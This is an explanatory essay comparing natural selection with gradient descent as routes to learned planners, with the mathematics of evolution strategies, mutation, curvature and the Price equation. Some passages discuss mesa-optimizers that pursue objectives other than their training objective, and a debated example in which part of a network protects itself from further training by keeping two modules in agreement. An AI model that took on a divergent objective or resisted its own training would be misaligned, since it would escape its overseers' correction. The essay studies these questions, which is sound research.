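# Natural Selection, Gradient Descent and the Emergence of General Planners

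## The two claims and the terms they need

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a system in small steps, as judged by some measure of success. In natural selection the measure is reproduction. Organisms that leave more offspring pass on more copies of their genes, so gene variants that help organisms reproduce become common over many generations. Gradient descent trains nearly all modern neural networks. A network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each one would reduce the network's error on a sample of examples, shifts them all slightly in those directions, and repeats with new examples.

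Natural selection produced humans, who can imagine the results of an action that none of their ancestors took and use that to decide whether to take it. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether to expect gradient descent to produce planners too. The question matters to them because a system that plans can pursue its goals in ways that its training never covered. Part of the disagreement is about the feedback that each process uses, and this part reduces to two claims that people often hold together.

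The claim about natural selection is that it pushes towards general-purpose algorithms because it acts on an organism's whole life. A mutation can help or harm its carrier throughout that life, so one that improves the handling of situations in general brings a benefit in all of them, while a trick for a single situation brings very little. An essay from 2025, *Against Yudkowsky’s evolution analogy for AI x-risk [unfinished]*, adds a mechanical reason. Searching for a good option is a loop of proposing something, evaluating it and proposing something else. Genes build physical structures such as neurons, which act repeatedly throughout the animal's life, so a single mutation can introduce a part that runs such a loop.

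The 2025 essay claims that gradient descent builds many local rules because it computes a separate correction for each parameter. Each correction reflects how the error would change if only that parameter moved. A search procedure has many parts that are worth little until the others exist, so the essay argues that separate corrections would assemble one only by a big coincidence. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, each weight also acts just once per pass through the network, so every round of a loop would need its own copy in the weights. Its author posted the essay unfinished after finding a paper that seemed to refute it, in which small transformers had learned something like gradient descent internally, but later concluded that the paper did not refute it.

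Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner writes, "Loss functions chisel circuits into networks." The loss is the number that measures a network's error. Turner argues that it supplies a stream of changes to how the network computes and need not become a goal inside it. Rewarding an agent for putting away trash strengthens whatever computations led to that action. After many such events, Turner expects many influences on the agent's decisions, each active in its own contexts. This view is called shard theory. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, credits it to Turner and Quintin Pope. The theory allows for planning. One of Turner's examples is a learned routine that, when a diamond is near, proposes getting to it as a subgoal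 to plan for. But Turner doubts that training would usually end in a single planner with a single objective.

Both essays attack Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison of evolution with AI training. Yudkowsky expects outer loops of either sort to repeat what happened with humans, whose abilities spread far beyond the ancestral environment and whose goals diverged from reproduction. Turner quotes the passage on the personal website TurnTrout and replies that learning within a human lifetime resembles AI training much more closely than evolution does.

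### Rules and plans in a maze

Imagine a rat, or a program steering a simulated rat, that has to find food in a maze. It could follow rules such as turning left at the striped wall, continuing while the smell gets stronger, and staying out of the narrow corridor. Each of these is a contextual heuristic, a learned rule that applies in certain situations and works there without comparing outcomes. Alternatively, it could use an internal map to predict where each available route ends, then take the shortest one that reaches food. A general planner is a system that can predict the results of possible actions and use those predictions to choose among them in many kinds of situations, including new ones. The rat or program would qualify if it could plan this way in unfamiliar mazes and for other problems, such as opening a latch or dodging a rival.

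Suppose someone blocks the usual corridor overnight. In the morning, the planner removes that route from its map and takes the next best one. The rule-follower turns left at the striped wall as usual and walks into the barrier, unless it has a rule for barriers. Such exceptions make behaviour hard to interpret, because a large enough set of rules can look like planning in every situation anyone thinks to test.

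Most of the terms for what shapes such a system come from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, the paper this debate grew out of. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through a space of possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. The outer optimizer, which the paper calls the "base optimizer", is the process that shapes a system from outside. For the rat this is natural selection, and for the program it is gradient descent. When the resulting system itself searches, it is a mesa-optimizer, a term the paper coined using "mesa" as the counterpart of "meta". Some later writing, such as *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans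 will create AGI*, uses "outer algorithm" and "inner algorithm" for the same pair.

A mesa-optimizer need not be a general planner. A program that can only search for routes through mazes is still a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer's objective also need not match the outer objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may instead learn to search competently for red things.

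The remaining term is credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system to strengthen or weaken after a result. The rat has made perhaps a hundred turns by the time it eats, and most of them had little to do with its success. In CHAI's example, the result is a friend's smile, which activates a person's reward centre and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to tell a joke. Gradient descent uses calculus to assign credit to each weight, but natural selection doesn't assign credit to the parts of a single animal. A rat that eats well leaves more young, and they inherit its useless genes along with its useful ones. The useful genes separate from the useless ones only over generations, as breeding shuffles them into new combinations.

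### Why search might pay

In the 2019 account, whether an outer optimizer should produce a system that searches depends mainly on the task. Tic-tac-toe needs no search, since a short set of rules is enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go have far too many positions for that, and the best programs of the time combined learned heuristics with a hand-coded tree search.

In Hubinger and colleagues' account, reliable performance requires a minimum amount of optimization, meaning selection among possible policies. They measure it in bits, with one bit for each halving of the possibilities. The outer optimizer can supply this optimization during training by tuning rules, or the learned system can supply it while running by searching. A search only has to find a good action for the current situation, while rules have to work in every situation the system encounters.

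Their model makes this precise. Suppose the environment contains *N* situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. The outer optimizer has *P* bits to spend, roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. Building a search that contributes *x* bits in every situation costs *f(x)* of them, and the remainder goes into tuning rules, spread over all *N* situations. Each situation then receives

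(*P* − *f(x)*) / *N* + *x*

bits in total, and the model assumes that the outer optimizer settles on the *x* that makes this largest. Nothing divides the second term by *N*, because a search, once built, runs afresh each time. Setting the derivative to zero gives *f′(x)* = *N*: improving the search pays until one more bit of it costs *N* bits of training.

Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 1,000 and *f(x)* is 10*x*². With a single maze, the best *x* is 0.05, so nearly the whole budget goes into rules for that maze. With 100 mazes, rules alone would supply 10 bits per maze, but the best mixture uses 250 bits for a 5-bit search and supplies 12.5 bits per maze. With 1,000 mazes, rules alone would supply 1 bit per maze, while putting the whole budget into search would supply 10.

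*Natural Selection, Gradient Descent and the Emergence of General Planners* calls this a toy model with questionable assumptions. One is that building a search takes the same resources however many situations there are. Another is that the situations have nothing in common, which probably favors search more. Real mazes share a lot, and a rule like "follow the smell" can work in most of them, so the effective *N* may be much smaller than the number of mazes.

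A separate argument concerns program size. Turn-by-turn directions through a long maze are long, while a procedure for solving any maze is short. In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a forum-post version of the same analysis, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that an outer optimizer with a strong enough bias towards short programs might find a solver for all mazes after training on just one. They expect nearly every training method to favor simplicity to some degree. A penalty on running time has the opposite effect, since rules worked out in advance are quick and search is slow. Training must also be able to reach the search procedure through small steps, each roughly an improvement, although half a search procedure may be useless.

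Very little of this depends on the form of the feedback. *P* counts bits, and the formula is the same whether they arrive as one score per organism or as a correction for every weight. Hubinger and colleagues put gradient descent in the same class, local search, as genetic algorithms, which mutate candidates and keep the fittest. They name one difference between evolution and deep learning, the "information funnel". Selection acts on DNA, which builds the brain only indirectly, and this puts pressure on the brain's design to be compact, whereas gradient descent sets the weights directly. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* draws the same contrast and adds that current networks have, if anything, far more parameters than they need. The funnel is therefore a rival explanation of the human case, because it could have favoured planners whatever form the feedback took.

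### Three properties of a training signal

People often describe evolution's feedback as sparse and gradient descent's as dense. The word "sparse" runs together three properties that can vary separately.

Signal frequency is how often the outer optimizer receives feedback. A trainer can reward the rat at each correct turn or only at the food. Signal resolution is whether the feedback is one score for the whole system or a separate correction for each parameter. The trainer may know only that one rat did better than another, or may know whether to strengthen each connection in the rat's brain. Evaluation breadth is the range of situations that influence whether the process keeps or drops a change. That range could be a single maze, or a thousand mazes as well as exposure to cats and winter weather.

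| Process | Signal frequency | Signal resolution | Evaluation breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | About once per lifetime | One score per organism | Whole lives, across all carriers of a gene variant |
| Next-word training | Every word | A correction for each parameter | The passages in one batch |
| Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer | Once per answer | A correction for each parameter | The prompts and answers in one batch |
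| Evolution strategy | Once per scored copy | One score per copy | Whatever tasks the experimenter scores each copy on |

Natural selection is by far the slowest of these. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023, also circulated as *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*), compares it with the learning animals do within a single lifetime, and calls the rise of human abilities a bad analogy for AI training. Midler and Vazquez (2026) describe selection as shaping the initial state of a brain that then does its own learning. The essayist Gwern, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, sees an advantage that compensates for the slowness, which is that selection works from real outcomes, death and reproduction, while a faster learner may work from a misleading signal.

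In next-word training, a language model predicts each successive word of a text, and its error on every word contributes to the correction of its weights. Each weight's correction is an average over the passages in a batch. Training applies the correction without first checking whether it helps on other text, and later batches can undo it.

Reinforcement learning with one reward per answer gives feedback at low frequency but high resolution. The model writes an answer, perhaps thousands of words long, and receives a single number, such as 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. A policy-gradient method then makes the actions in that answer more or less likely according to the reward. In its simplest form, it multiplies the reward, usually after subtracting an average, by the gradient of the log-probability of the answer. This gives every parameter its own correction, but the corrections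 are noisy because wasted steps in a successful answer get the same reward as useful ones.

An evolution strategy also changes every parameter. It perturbs them all at random, scores each perturbed copy as a whole and moves towards the better ones. A copy's score doesn't show which of its changes helped, so the method averages over many copies to separate the helpful changes from the noise.

We can therefore learn little from comparing a human with a language model trained only to predict the next word, because the processes that produced them differ in all three properties and in the information funnel. Narrower comparisons are more informative. For example, reinforcement learning and an evolution strategy can train the same model on the same tasks with the same reward, so they differ mainly in resolution.

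### What each claim predicts

If selection on whole systems favours general planners, a method that scores whole systems should produce them more readily than gradient descent does, given the same tasks and the same kind of network. The systems it produces should cope with the blocked corridor. The effect should grow with evaluation breadth and fade when every candidate faces one narrow task. Systems that evolved in varied surroundings but remained bundles of rules would count against the claim, and there are many possible examples in nature. Hubinger and colleagues use plants as their example of organisms that rely only on heuristics.

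If corrections for each parameter favour local rules, then gradient-trained networks should look like collections of local rules inside, even after long training on varied tasks, and they should fail in situations that no rule covers. A network with a working search inside would be strong evidence against the 2025 essay, which holds that such loops should be very hard to reach by gradient descent. It would be weaker evidence against Turner's view, since shards can use planning. A network in which one objective governed every choice would be harder to reconcile with Turner's view.

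Unlike the two claims, the 2019 argument predicts that the task mostly determines whether a system learns rules or search. The same training method should then produce rules on narrow tasks and search on diverse ones, with either form of feedback. Testing this prediction against the two claims requires cases in which the feedback changed while the task stayed fixed, or the reverse. It also helps if somebody has looked inside the system, because success in new mazes is only indirect evidence of search.

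## A small network trained by mutation and by gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, trained a small network with 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine curve, both by gradient descent and by a crude form of evolution. The evolutionary method changed every parameter at random and kept the change only if the network's overall error did not rise. Its only feedback was therefore one number for the whole network, while gradient descent computed a correction for each parameter. They ran the evolutionary method 100 times from the same starting network and averaged each parameter across the runs. The averaged network was almost identical to the one that gradient descent produced.

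On this task, signal resolution made almost no difference to the average outcome. The mathematics behind this result is fairly short, and it also shows when the two methods give different results.

### Three update rules

Let θ stand for the network's *d* parameters and *F*(θ) for its score, with higher scores better. Gradient descent moves each parameter in proportion to its effect on the score:

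θ ← θ + α ∇*F*(θ)

The gradient ∇*F* lists how fast the score would rise with each parameter, and α sets the step size. (With a loss in place of a score, the plus becomes a minus.)

An evolution strategy (ES) never calculates ∇*F*. In the version that Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, used to train walking robots and Atari players, each round draws *N* random perturbations ε₁ … ε_N. Each contains one number per parameter, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The method scores the *N* perturbed copies θ + σε_i, where σ sets the size of the perturbations, and then updates the original:

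θ ← θ + α · (1/*N*σ) · Σ *F*(θ + σε_i) ε_i

Perturbations that scored well count for more in the sum.

A mutate-and-keep-the-best genetic algorithm makes *M* perturbed copies of θ and replaces θ with the best copy only if it scores at least as well as θ. With *M* = 1, this is the rule from the sine-curve experiment. The genetic algorithm uses the scores only to choose which parameters to keep, whereas an evolution strategy also uses the scores of the copies that did badly to update θ.

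### From one score to a correction for every weight

An evolution strategy climbs a blurred version of the score. Define *J*(θ) as the average of *F*(θ + σε) over all perturbations, which is the average score of a cloud of networks centred on θ. As an integral, *J*(θ) = ∫ *F*(*z*) *p*(*z*) d*z*, where *p* is the normal density centred on θ. Shifting θ moves the cloud but leaves the score at each point *z* unchanged, so only *p* needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to θ is *p*(*z*)(*z* − θ)/σ². Substituting *z* = θ + σε gives

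∇*J*(θ) = (1/σ) · E[*F*(θ + σε) ε]

where E means the average over perturbations. The sum in the ES rule is a sample estimate of the right-hand side. As Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, point out, the formula works even when *F* has jumps and therefore no gradient of its own in places.

For each weight, the formula is a covariance. If the copies in which the weight went up tended to score better than the others, the formula increases it. The method assigns credit by correlation, using the scores and its record of the random changes.

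For small σ, the score of a copy is roughly *F*(θ) + σ *g*·ε, where *g* is the ordinary gradient. The constant *F*(θ) averages out because the perturbations have mean zero, and the average of (*g*·ε)ε is *g*. With a finite sample the constant leaves an error, but *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) proves that this error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Low resolution therefore makes the gradient estimate noisy but doesn't bias it.

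### How much noise

Suppose that the score is linear and that the experimenter has subtracted the constant. Each sample then contributes (*g*·ε)ε to the estimate. Along the gradient these contributions average |*g*|, the gradient's length. In each of the other *d* − 1 directions they average zero, but after *N* samples an error of about |*g*|/√*N* remains. Together these errors have a length of about |*g*|√((*d* − 1)/*N*). The cosine between the estimate and the true gradient, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, is therefore about

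1/√(1 + *d*/*N*)

| Parameters | Samples per step | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.71 |
| 3.27 million | 10,000 | 0.055 |
| 7 billion | 30 | 0.00007 |

Measuring the scores more precisely would not help much. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2025) shows that an estimate from one random direction has a variance of (*d* − 1)|*g*|² even when the slope along that direction is known exactly. Reducing this variance requires sampling more directions.

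In *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017) measured the noise in ES gradient estimates for a network of 3.27 million parameters that learned to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST. With 10,000 perturbations per step, the correlation between the ES estimate and the true gradient averaged 3.9%, while the formula predicts 5.5%. Reaching a correlation of 20% took about 274,000 perturbations, twice what the formula predicts. The formula matches both measurements almost exactly if the number of independent directions was half the number of perturbations. That would happen if the ES tested each perturbation together with its opposite, as Salimans and colleagues did, but this is a guess.

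Even when the correlation with the true gradient was 3.9%, the network reached 96.99% accuracy after 2,000 updates, compared with 98.69% for gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues then added random noise to gradient descent until its steps had the same correlation with the true gradient. The resulting learning curve nearly matched that of the ES, including the small ups and downs caused by the batches of images. Because this compares the whole course of training rather than only the end, it is good evidence that an evolution strategy with small perturbations behaves like gradient descent plus noise.

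Such poor directions are good enough because the useful part of each step points the same way, while the noise points in a new random direction each time. On a constant slope, progress is proportional to the number of steps, but the accumulated noise grows only as the square root of that number. With 10,000 parameters and 100 samples per step, the cosine between the total movement and the direction of steepest improvement rises from 0.1 after one step to about 0.7 after 100 steps.

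Gradient estimates can be noisy too. Salimans and colleagues note that in the simplest policy-gradient methods, the variance of the estimate grows nearly in proportion to the number of actions before the reward, while the variance of an evolution strategy's estimate does not. In a long task with a single reward at the end, a gradient estimate that gives each parameter its own correction may be no more informative than a set of scores for whole networks.

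### Why mutation follows the slope

The mutate-and-keep rule follows the gradient on average without using an averaging formula. When a mutation is small enough, only its component along the gradient affects the score. The rule keeps the mutation if that component is positive, which happens half the time. Counting rejected mutations as zero movement, the average movement along the gradient is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, per try. Sideways movements are equally likely in either direction, so they cancel on average.

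The average step is 0.4σ whether the slope is steep or gentle, so this is gradient descent with a fixed average step length. Whitelam and colleagues also analysed a softer rule that accepts a rise of Δ in the loss with probability e^(−βΔ). For small mutations, its average step equals that of ordinary gradient descent with step size βσ²/2. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2026) derives a similar limit and adds that the relation holds in only one direction, because mutation can also make large jumps that don't follow the local slope.

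The proof assumes a smooth, fixed score, mutations equally likely in all directions, and a nonzero gradient. It also assumes that the slope hardly changes over the length of one mutation. This assumption is harder to satisfy in larger networks, because a mutation of *d* parameters has a length of about σ√*d*. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the ES update approaches the ordinary gradient in large networks when σ shrinks faster than 1/√*d*. For a million parameters, that suggests a σ well below 0.001.

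Similar reasoning applies to some simple models of natural selection. In the simplest, a parent leaves an exact copy and a mutant, and the fitter of the two is more likely to continue the line. In a population version, each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next one appears. In another, several mutations spread at once and are mixed among the offspring, so that each spreads or dies out according to its own effect on fitness. In all of these models, if mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction, the expected change points along the gradient of fitness. But the models require a fixed fitness function and a genome made of continuous numbers. A real rat's fitness depends on cats and other rats, its DNA is discrete, and its recombination is more complicated than in the models.

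The noise in selection also differs from the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random batches of examples. Sampling noise from the batches moves related weights together. If every example pushes one weight by *s* and another by 2*s*, with *s* varying around zero, gradient descent always moves the second weight twice as far as the first, in the same direction, while random mutation moves them independently. Calling selection a form of stochastic gradient descent therefore goes too far, even when their average steps agree.

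### Curvature and effective rank

Sideways noise doesn't change the loss on a perfectly even slope, but on a curved surface it raises the loss by an amount that depends on the Hessian, the table of the loss's second derivatives. The Hessian's entry for parameters *i* and *j* gives how fast the slope along *i* changes as *j* changes. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the surface's principal directions. For the loss *x*² + 3*y*², these are 2 along *x* and 6 along *y*.

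Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, used the Hessian to estimate how much slower mutation is than gradient descent. With one mutant per generation and a loss *U*, the expected change per try is about

−σ|∇*U*|/√(2π) + σ² tr(*H*)/4

where tr(*H*) is the sum of all the curvatures. The first term is progress down the slope and the second is the cost of sideways noise. With the best choice of σ, the loss falls by |∇*U*|²/(2π tr(*H*)) per try. Gradient descent can safely take a step of size 1/λ, where λ is the largest curvature, and this lowers the loss by roughly |∇*U*|²/λ. The slowdown is therefore about 2π · tr(*H*)/λ.

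The ratio tr(*H*)/λ, called the effective rank, is roughly the number of directions that curve about as much as the most curved one. For *x*² + 3*y*² it is 8/6, or 1.3. If 10,000 parameters all have equal curvature, it is 10,000, and mutation needs about 63,000 times as many steps as gradient descent. But neural networks tend to have a few sharply curved directions and many nearly flat ones. If the *k*th curvature is proportional to *k*^(−1.3), the effective rank of a 10,000-parameter network is 3.7, and mutation needs about 23 times as many steps as gradient descent. With a million parameters, it needs 24 times as many.

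Whitelam cites measured exponents between 0.8 and 1.3. At 0.8 the slowdown does grow with size, but for a billion parameters it is a factor of about 2,000, far less than the parameter count. The estimate assumes a fixed surface that curves upwards in every direction, and Whitelam describes it as a scaling argument for real networks rather than a proof. It may help explain results such as those in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes* (2023), where Malladi, Gao and colleagues tuned a 30-billion-parameter model without calculating gradients, although theory had predicted that this would be hopelessly slow.

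Curvature also makes evolution strategies (ES) behave differently from mutate-and-keep rules. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained an MNIST network of about 60,000 parameters with 16 perturbed copies per step. The network kept improving even though the copies did worse than the network they came from for nearly all of training. This contradicts Salimans and colleagues, who wrote that an ES can improve a network only if some perturbed copies beat it. A rule that keeps only improvements would hardly have changed the network.

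A made-up example shows how this can happen. It has 10,000 parameters, a slope of 1 in one direction, a downward curvature of 0.01 in every direction, and σ = 0.1. Curvature lowers each copy's score by about 0.5, while the slope typically raises or lowers it by about 0.1, so practically every copy is worse than the original. But the copies are all nearly the same distance from the original, so curvature lowers their scores by about the same amount and their ranking still reflects the slope. Averaging 100 of them, weighted by relative score, cancels most of the sideways movement, so a step that moves 0.1 up the slope loses only about 0.005 to curvature. When tuning a language model, Dailey and colleagues also tried following only the best of 30 copies, scaled down to a normal step. This made progress, but less than the weighted sum did.

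### Two parts that help only together

The 2025 essay's case against learned search depends on search having parts that are each worth little until the others exist. Suppose a network needs one part that proposes options and another that evaluates them. Let *a* and *b* be their strengths, and let the score be *F* = *ab*. The gradient is (*b*, *a*), so gradient descent changes each part in proportion to the other's strength. When *a* = *b* = 0, the gradient is zero and neither part changes.

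Blurring the score does not help, because the two perturbations are independent and the average of (*a* + σε₁)(*b* + σε₂) is just *ab*. Starting from zero, an evolution strategy therefore gets no average push either. A mutate-and-keep rule does improve from there, because a mutant scores σ²ε₁ε₂, which is positive whenever the two changes have the same sign. This happens in half of all tries, and the average gain per try is σ²/π.

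Whitelam warns that the correspondence with gradient descent can break down at points like this, where the gradient vanishes. The average step would not reveal the breakdown, because as many mutation runs move to two positive strengths as to two negative ones, and their steps average to zero. All three rules therefore have the same average step here, but only mutate-and-keep reliably raises the score. Averaging its successful runs would give *a* = *b* = 0 again, a network with neither part.

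How much this supports the 2025 essay depends on where training starts. From *a* = *b* = 0.01 with a step size of 0.1, both strengths grow by 10% per step and reach 1 after 49 steps. Networks begin with random weights, and almost any random start eventually leads away from the trap, as does the sampling noise in an evolution strategy. So gradient descent can build the parts of a search procedure even if they aren't useful alone, as long as each already exists in some weak form.

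Longer chains are harder to train. If the score is the product of ten parts and each has a strength of 0.1, the gradient for each part is one billionth. The gains from mutation are also tiny, and a little noise in the score would hide them. Larger mutations don't solve the problem in general. Suppose the score is 1 when every part exceeds 1 and 0 otherwise, so the gradient is zero across the whole plateau. With σ = 0.5, a single mutation from zero has about a 1 in 1,900 chance of pushing two parts past the threshold at once. For ten parts, the chance is about 1 in 27 quadrillion. Scoring whole systems can get a population across a small gap, but it can't assemble a complicated procedure in a single step.

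### Two modules that must agree

Alignment researchers have argued over a related example about whether part of a network could protect itself from further training. The network contains two identical modules and a check that passes on their outputs if they agree and outputs zero if they don't. Random mutation almost never changes both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutant fails and the modules stay as they are. According to the example, gradient descent does change both modules together, because when they agree, the steepest direction keeps them in agreement.

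One objection was that this holds in theory, but that in practice gradient descent can change the modules only very slowly. A check that demands exact equality has no gradient at the point of agreement, so this example replaces it with a smooth penalty, *K* times the squared distance between the weights of the two modules. When the modules match, the penalty has no slope and both receive the same correction. But every direction in which they diverge has a curvature of 4*K*, and gradient descent is stable only with step sizes smaller than 1/(2*K*). With *K* = 10,000, the limit is 0.00005. If the modules can agree in their outputs while differing in their weights, the set of agreeing settings may also curve, and then every straight step leaves it slightly.

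Mutation still works under a smooth check, but it is even slower than gradient descent. If each module has 1,000 weights, the penalty creates 1,000 equally curved directions, so the effective rank is 1,000. By Whitelam's formula, mutation then needs about 6,300 times as many steps as gradient descent.

Another objection did not involve the check. Suppose an animal classifier relies on two separate computations, the number of legs and the size of the body, and each has a fault that makes it fail on the same rare input. Repairing one fault has almost no effect while the other remains, so neither gets corrected. The reply was that if two small changes each have no effect on a smooth score, making both has no effect either. This is true of first-order effects, which are all that a gradient measures. But if *a* and *b* are the amounts of repair, this is the case *F* = *ab* again, and a mutation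 that happens to repair both faults a little will raise the score.

### Larger perturbations change the objective

With larger perturbations, an evolution strategy no longer approximates the gradient of the original score. To second order, the blurred score is

*J*(θ) ≈ *F*(θ) + (σ²/2) · (sum of the curvatures of *F* at θ)

Curvature is negative at a peak, and more strongly so at a sharp one, so blurring lowers sharp peaks more than broad ones. For example, blurring with σ = 0.2 lowers a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.1 to about 0.45, but lowers one of height 0.7 and width 1 only to about 0.69, so the second peak becomes the higher one.

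Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) demonstrated this on surfaces with two parameters in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*. On a ridge that narrowed as it rose, ES with a wide spread stopped partway because too many of its copies fell off the sides, while gradient-following reached the end. On a surface with small peaks on the way to a large one, ES with a wide spread passed over the small peaks, while gradient-following got stuck on the first. ES with a wide spread could also cross a flat gap when there was higher ground beyond it, and stayed where it was when there was not. Shrinking the spread, σ, removed these differences. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) similarly concludes that a small search spread commits an evolutionary algorithm to the nearest peak.

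Lehman and colleagues then compared networks of about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated humanoid. They trained the networks with ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO, a policy-gradient method, and chose ten from each method that walked about equally well. They perturbed each network 1,000 times and compared its median score after perturbation with its original score. The ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than the others.

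The robustness seems to come from optimising the average score of a wide cloud of networks. Scoring whole networks is not enough to produce it, since the genetic algorithm also does that and its walkers were the most fragile, worse than those from TRPO. The genetic algorithm had trained with mutations about nine times smaller, because larger ones destabilised it. Robustness to damaged weights is also different from coping with a blocked corridor, and Lehman and colleagues leave open whether one leads to the other.

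### Slack for parts that do not help

Some alignment researchers argue that mutation leaves slack, or room for useless or self-serving parts to survive. If part of a network makes the output worse, gradient descent weakens that part, its inputs and its outputs, while making the rest of the network less sensitive to it. A genetic algorithm selects offspring only by their overall score, so a harmful part can survive alongside a helpful change, which biologists call hitchhiking.

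Suppose the score is *x* − 0.1*h*, where *h* is the strength of a mildly harmful part. Gradient descent lowers *h* at every step. A mutate-and-keep rule accepts any mutation that raises the score, even if it also raises *h*, and *h* rises in about 47% of the mutations it accepts. On average, *h* still falls, as the equivalence predicts, but after 100 accepted mutations it is higher than at the start in about a fifth of runs.

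The argument is weaker for parts that are merely useless. If a part has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero and gradient descent doesn't change it, unless training also shrinks all weights slightly at each step. Mutation keeps changing such a part at random, which would soon break an elaborate mechanism. So an intricate part that does nothing during training may last longer under gradient descent than under mutation.

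The slack argument also describes an idealised form of gradient descent. In practice, trainers cap very large gradients, average over batches in which one example's loss can offset another's gain, and sometimes include components that gradients can't pass through. A loss surface with very uneven curvature can also leave a harmful part in place for a long time. The argument covers only networks whose outputs don't influence their future training data, which excludes reinforcement learning agents because they learn from the results of their own actions.

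### What equal average steps leave open

Where the score is smooth and changes are small, feedback from one score for the whole network changes the weights in the same average direction as a separate correction for each weight. If slightly more planning raises the score, both kinds of feedback will tend to increase planning, and if a local rule raises the score faster, both will favour the rule. So if low-resolution feedback favours planners, the cause must be the noise, the size of the mutations or what happens where the gradient vanishes.

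Whitelam and colleagues go further and infer from the matching averages that networks from both methods will generalise in the same way. That is reasonable while the runs stay close together. But mutation did not produce the average network in the sine-curve experiment, and individual runs scattered on either side of it. If a surface has one peak for networks that follow a set of rules and another for networks that plan, noise could send some runs to each. The average network would then lie between the peaks and might do neither well. In the walking tasks of Salimans and colleagues, ES produced humanoids that walked sideways or backwards, gaits they never saw with TRPO.

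These experiments are also limited as evidence about planning. Fitting a sine curve or recognising a digit does not involve choosing among actions, so neither method would favour a planner on these tasks. Walking involves actions, but neither Salimans and colleagues nor Lehman and colleagues tested whether their humanoids predicted the results of a step before taking it.

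## Animal evolution: what one score per lifetime produced

Some writers on alignment argue that evolution favors general algorithms much more strongly than gradient descent does. They reason that a great deal happens in a lifetime, whereas gradient descent's corrections only have to suit the examples they came from.

By one estimate, a human cortical neuron fires roughly 240 million times during the 50 or so years in which a person can reproduce, or about once every six or seven seconds, while a neuron in a language model acts once per training example. A mutation that alters such cortical neurons affects behaviour many times before its full effect on reproduction is known, so a mutation that helps on a few occasions but hinders on the rest will tend to disappear.

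The estimate counts how often a neuron acts, not how varied the situations are. A neuron can fire 240 million times in the same few situations. The figure for language models also depends on what counts as an example. A transformer computes each neuron once for every word in a passage, so "once" is right only if each predicted word counts as a separate example. Training also averages over a batch, which can contain millions of words, so a neuron may act millions of times before its weights change.

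Readers also pointed out that models that reason at length before answering use each neuron thousands of times per answer, so the argument seems to imply that they are much more likely than ordinary language models to become planners. A defender of the argument conceded that gradient descent has an advantage in building planners because it changes many weights at once. On this view, evolution changes one thing at a time, and each change has to be useful by itself. One reply was that a single mutation can have many effects, and that gradient descent also needs each weight's change to help. Another was that genetic effects are mostly modular, and that adding the separate effects of two variants usually gives the best prediction of their combined effect. If so, selection needs some way to separate out each variant's contribution.

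### Credit for genes

A rat with a keen nose and weak teeth gets one score, its number of surviving pups, which doesn't show which trait mattered. But each parent passes on only half its genes, after recombination has swapped stretches between paired chromosomes. Over enough generations, the variant for a keen nose appears in rats with strong teeth and weak teeth, and in large rats and small ones. If its carriers leave more young on average across these combinations, the variant becomes more common. The population therefore accumulates an estimate of each variant's average effect, in the form of the variants' frequencies, even though each rat supplies only one score.

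The Price equation, which George Price published in *Selection and Covariance* (1970), describes this bookkeeping exactly:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*)

Here *w* is an individual's number of offspring, *z* is its value for some trait, and Δ*z* is its offspring's average value for that trait minus its own. A bar means the population average. Each parent contributes once per offspring, so the next generation's average trait value is E[*w*(*z* + Δ*z*)]/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ gives E(*wz*) − w̄z̄, which is the covariance of *w* and *z*, plus the equation's second term, E(*w*Δ*z*).

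For example, two rats in a group of four carry the keen-nose variant. The carriers leave three pups each and the others leave one each, and we ignore the other parent. With *z* = 1 for carriers and 0 for the rest, the covariance between *z* and the number of pups is 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5. Dividing by the average of two pups gives a rise of 0.25 in the share of carriers, from 50% to 75%, which matches the count of six carriers among the eight pups.

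Suppose the same two carriers also have a useless variant that kinks the tail. Its covariance with offspring number is also 0.5, so it spreads equally fast by hitchhiking. In a large population where recombination has distributed kinked tails evenly among rats with good and bad noses, the covariance is zero and selection does not change the variant's frequency. Recombination takes much longer to separate genes that are close together on a chromosome.

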